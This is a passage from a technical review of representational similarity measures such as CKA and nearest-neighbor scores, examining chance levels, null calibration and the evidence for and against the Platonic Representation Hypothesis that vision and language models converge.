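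In a small image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved the last hidden layer's representations of one group of images in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and moved versions fell to nearly 0, but a single linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained the network to make its first and last layers look alike, which raised CKA as intended and lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%. When they retrained it to make all layers look alike, the network did so partly by moving some images of one class far from the rest, although the training objective did not specify this method.

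They add that ordinary training may not produce such changes, and that they don't mean to discredit CKA. They advise using several measures and being most careful with models whose training history is unknown, such as downloaded ones.

Extra directions can have a similar effect to outlying inputs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a k-dimensional representation with a copy that also contains strong noise in many irrelevant dimensions. With P inputs, plug-in CKA falls to at most roughly √(k/P), which is 0.1 for ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs.

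#### Later responses

Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the inputs in an outlier test adapted from Davari and colleagues. The triplet index can't fall below about 0.94 in this test, because about 94% of triplets (0.98³) contain none of the moved inputs. The result held for 10,000 responses of a vision transformer as well as for artificial data. The drawback is that the index gives no extra weight to inputs that a network really treats as extreme.

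Ordinary comparisons also appear fairly stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared many vision models on random subsets of ImageNet and found that linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, ten per class. Repeating the calculation on 500 such subsets gave consistent values for every pair of models. But each random subset contains about the same share of dominant images, so the scores can be stable and still depend on a few percent of the inputs. A better check is to recompute CKA without the images that evoke the largest responses, as Nguyen and colleagues did in effect.

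## Chance scores, layer search and the claim that large models converge

Larger models tend to have wider layers and more of them. Both can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common, so a chart of similarity against model size can slope upward regardless of what the models have learned. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) contains the most debated charts of this kind.

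### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of the world. A photograph and its caption record the same event, so a good enough vision model and a good enough language model should end up with the same pattern of similarities between inputs.

They prove this for an idealized case in which each record contains all the information about its event. The learners practice telling records of events that happened close together in time from records of unrelated events, and their inner products approach

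$$k(a,b)=\log\frac{\Pr(a,b)}{\Pr(a)\Pr(b)}+\text{constant}$$

where Pr(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur close together. The right-hand side depends only on the events, so images and text lead to the same Gram matrix. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover them.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 image classification tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as nearest neighbors. Many of the 78 had been trained on artificial images, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in training data rather than ability.

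The evidence for convergence between vision and language models comes from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues computed the mutual nearest-neighbor score with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest. Better language models scored higher with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The best score was only 0.16, on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and identical neighborhoods would score 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak alignment.

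They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbors partly because CKA also depends on how a model compares unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is sensible, but the hypothesis is about the complete pattern of similarities, and the main evidence for it covers only neighborhoods.

### Wider layers and longer searches

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, describes two confounders, width and depth. Width matters because wider layers usually use more dimensions, and the chance level of plug-in CKA rises with the number of dimensions used relative to the number of inputs. In the Wikipedia experiment, the models had between 0.19 and 8 neurons per input.

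Width also inflates the scores of models whose representations are partly similar. With the number of inputs fixed, plug-in CKA approaches 1 as layers widen, even if the true value is much lower. For example, suppose the true CKA is 0.25 and all dimensions of both layers are equally strong. With 1,024 inputs, the plug-in score is about 0.37 for layers of 192 neurons and 0.92 for layers of 8,192.

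Depth matters because nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model. Researchers therefore try every pair and report the maximum. A 24-layer model and a 40-layer model offer 960 chances for a lucky match. If chance scores have mean μ and typical scatter σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most about

$$\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

even if the pairs aren't independent. In a simulation with unrelated layers, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

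For CKA, though, σ is small. Shi and colleagues show that the standard deviation of input-corrected CKA over all shuffles is exactly √(2/(P(P − 3))), which is 0.0014 for P = 1,024 inputs. Luck would typically add only about 0.01 or less to the best of 960 such scores. A search probably inflates plug-in CKA mainly because the layers of a real model differ in dimensionality and therefore in chance level, so a search through unrelated layers tends to find the pair with the highest chance level.

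### Moving the zero point

Null calibration, the remedy that Gröger, Wen and Brbić propose, works for any similarity score with a known maximum. For a score that runs up to 1, the steps are:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that photographs go with the wrong captions, and compute the score again. Do this 200 to 500 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st lowest of 201 scores.
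4. Report 0 if s is no higher than τ. Otherwise, rescale s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.10/0.50 = 0.20.

If a researcher reports the highest score across all layer pairs, each shuffled score must also be the highest across all pairs. Each shuffle puts the inputs in one new order for all layers of one model, and the program then recomputes the score for every layer pair and records the highest. Using the same order for all layers preserves the similarity between neighboring layers, which limits how many independent chances the search has to find a high score. In the simulation, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still left the reported score somewhat inflated.

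If two models are unrelated, the calibrated score is above 0 at most 5% of the time, for any measure and any distribution of responses. This guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Frames from the same video are not interchangeable, so an experimenter would have to shuffle whole videos instead of single frames.

#### What the calibrated score estimates

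A valid test for similarity isn't automatically a good estimate of its amount. For CKA, we can check this with the approximations from the earlier sections. Suppose that every neuron is observed, c is the true CKA, and a = γ_A/P and b = γ_B/P are the two participation ratios divided by the number of inputs. The plug-in score is then about

$$\frac{c+\sqrt{ab}}{\sqrt{(1+a)(1+b)}}$$

and the average shuffled score is the same expression with c = 0. If we use this average as the threshold, calibration gives

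$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{(1+a)(1+b)}-\sqrt{ab}}$$

When a = b, the denominator is 1 and calibration recovers c. This helps explain why calibrated CKA closely matched the result of Song's correction in the simulations of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The 95th percentile lies slightly above the average, so the actual calibrated score is slightly lower than c.

When the participation ratios differ, the denominator is greater than 1 and the result is too low. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs, the true CKA is 0.50 and the vision layer has γ = 20. The calibrated score is 0.50 if the language layer also has γ = 20, but 0.44 if it has γ = 500. Calibration can therefore lower the scores of larger language models merely because their layers use more dimensions, a problem that Song's estimator doesn't have.

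Calibration also can't correct for the similarity lost when too few neurons are sampled, because shuffling leaves the inflated self-terms unchanged. With 20,000 inputs, two samples of 200 neurons from the earlier population with γ = 300 would still score about 0.40 instead of 1.

The simulations also included the neuron correction of Chun and colleagues. When two tables shared a signal, that estimator stayed near its maximum at every width, far above both calibrated CKA and Song's version. Gröger, Wen and Brbić conclude that it does not address inflation from width. But it may be estimating the similarity of infinitely wide layers, which would be 1 here if the added noise is independent across neurons and averages out.

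### Which trends survive calibration

The re-analysis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used the same 1,024 images and captions and compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
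| Input-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers only 48 pairs, from four versions of the vision model DINOv2, because shuffling is expensive for that score.

All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance, with CKA as well as with nearest neighbors. So vision and language models share some global structure, and the dispute is over whether better models share more of it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić propose that models converge only on shared local neighborhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two models with the same distances must also have the same neighbors.

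The raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA can be consistent with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues found, because even a small rise produces a high correlation if it is steady.

The row for input-corrected CKA is harder to explain. Its chance level is zero for every layer pair, so the threshold should typically be around 0.01 and calibration should change very little. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend of input-corrected CKA by at most 0.06. They measured trends within model families by rank correlation, whereas the re-analysis pooled all models and used ordinary correlation, but those differences alone don't explain a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Until someone explains the fall, this row is weak evidence against global convergence.

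#### Do models agree on local distances?

Another part of the Aristotelian hypothesis is that the same inputs are neighbors in different models, but at different distances. The evidence comes from CKA with a nonlinear kernel, exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between two responses and σ is the bandwidth. With σ = 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but most pairs of models were no more similar than expected by chance.

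This test probably couldn't have found agreement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that, among the same 1,024 items, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbor was 0.80 for DINOv2 and 0.50 for OpenLLaMA, a language model. For responses of length 1, these values correspond to squared distances of 0.4 and 1, and to kernel values of roughly e⁻²⁰ and e⁻⁵⁰. Apart from a few near-duplicates, each item would resemble only itself, so both Gram matrices would be almost entirely diagonal. That would explain the raw scores near 1 and leave almost no similarity between different items to compare.

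### A threshold set by other layers

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend can disappear because the maximum over layers is calibrated. The chance level of CKA depends on the participation ratios, so it differs between layer pairs. The threshold for the maximum is set by the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest observed score.

This can reverse a trend, as in the following made-up example. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.30 for a small language model and 0.36 for a large one, and the chance level for those layers is 0.05 in both cases. Among the other layers, the highest chance level is 0.10 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one. Calibrating the maximum gives about 0.22 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one. Calibrating only the best-matching layers would give 0.26 and 0.33.

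Nearest-neighbor scores have the same chance level for every layer pair, so they can't reverse in this way. Their trend stayed stable in the re-analysis, as we would expect whether or not neighborhoods differ in any deep way from global structure.

Shi and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing four families of language models with the same 17 vision models. For each family, the table shows the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA.

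| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the highest chance level. The trend disappeared or reversed where the highest chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score. The trend remained in Pythia, where each doubling of model size raised the raw score by 0.024 and the threshold by only 0.006.

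The researchers could also predict the thresholds from each model's own responses, without comparing any models. Combined with the raw scores, these predictions were enough to determine which of two calibrated scores was higher in 352 of 357 Pythia comparisons, and they were right in all 352. This is strong evidence that the thresholds depend on each model's own responses.

Some of Shi and colleagues' other predictions failed. They had expected the Pythia trend to weaken, but it didn't. They had also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to stay positive if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88. A threshold from the wrong layers can't explain that reversal. The penalty for unequal participation ratios might contribute to the reversal, because that penalty applies to each layer pair separately.

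With the middle or last layer chosen in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems fair because their results weaken the case against it without establishing it. The study includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant, and width and depth increase along with size.

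#### The effect of preprocessing

Clipping extreme activations mattered just as much. Huh and colleagues had done this before rescaling each response to length 1. After subtracting the average shuffled score, Shi and colleagues found that skipping the clipping changed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbors.

Calibration doesn't prevent this, because the observed and shuffled scores use the same preprocessing. The reversal also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, whose main support is that the neighbor trend survives calibration. The reversal was found in one family at one depth and may not be typical, but researchers should report trends with and without clipping.

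### Neighbors, trees and distances

The mutual nearest neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate these two differences.

For a global score that ignores exact distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all inputs. Each model's tree has P − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that the two trees share. In the cats and dogs example, network A's tree links the two cats, the two dogs, and one cat and dog of the same color. Network B's tree links the two black animals, the two white animals, and one pair of the same species. The trees share two of their three links, although no photograph has the same nearest neighbor in both networks.

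On the same 204 model pairs, with the same calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbor overlap did. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods.

Shi and colleagues point out that a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. These links made up about 85% of each tree and 88% of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as a neighbor score with k = 1. The remaining links join separate groups of neighbors and carry the global information. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these remaining links than expected by chance, but the sharing didn't clearly increase with model size. The tree results are therefore good evidence that models share some global structure, but weak evidence that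 they are converging on it.

#### Requiring the distances to match

You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log d_A-\log d_B\right|}{\tau_d}\right)$$

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, and τ_d sets the tolerance. With τ_d = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets a weight of about 0.39.

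| Tolerance τ_d | Neighbor score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores inevitably fall, because a stricter tolerance reduces every weight below 1. The rise with model size also flattened, for both neighbors and trees, which is more informative. Results were similar for 143 pairs of video and language models, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to still images.

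At the strictest settings, so little data remains that a flat trend could partly reflect noise. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA share about 6% of their nearest neighbors when k = 1, so their trees probably share 70 or 80 of 1,023 links. With 5.5% of the tree score left, the weights would add up to only about four full links.

A natural explanation would be that models agree on the order of distances but use different scales. Shi and colleagues prove that two idealized learners with different training objectives can differ in this way. A squared distance D in one learner becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))) in the other, where t is a setting of the training objective. This formula preserves the order of distances, so the learners' neighbor lists and spanning trees all match, but their CKA is below 1.

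Real vision and language models don't seem to follow this pattern. Shi and colleagues fitted the best straight line relating the two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve. The median reduction in mismatch was at most 0.12%. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from differences in which pairs of inputs are farther apart, and no change of scale can remove it.

### Closer neighbors in larger collections

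The ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 items are about the closest 1%. In a varied sample of Wikipedia images, such neighbors may share little more than a broad category. Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbors in much larger collections to test whether the agreement extends to finer distinctions.

For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a large collection, the nearest images to a photograph of a car might show cars in the same pose, while the nearest captions might describe the same model of car. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two vision models, kept stable scores, so using more data doesn't automatically lower the score. The scores between vision and language models also remained stable when k stayed at 1% of the collection.

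Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share only coarse structure. They add that the local agreement that remains after calibration and the global agreement that seems to disappear both reflect this coarse overlap.

Shi and colleagues reply that keeping k fixed in a larger collection tests agreement at a finer scale, so the lower score doesn't contradict the original one. With k = 10, their median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 among 256 images to 0.0085 among 16,384. The score expected by chance fell faster, so the median went from about 2 times chance to about 14 times chance, which shows that some fine-grained agreement remains. But Koepke and colleagues are right that a high multiple of chance doesn't show convergence, because identical representations would share all their neighbors at every scale.

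Alignment between language and vision models may no longer rise as language models become more capable. The calibration studies used language models from 2023 or earlier. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the original experiment with newer language models, alignment leveled off as those models improved.
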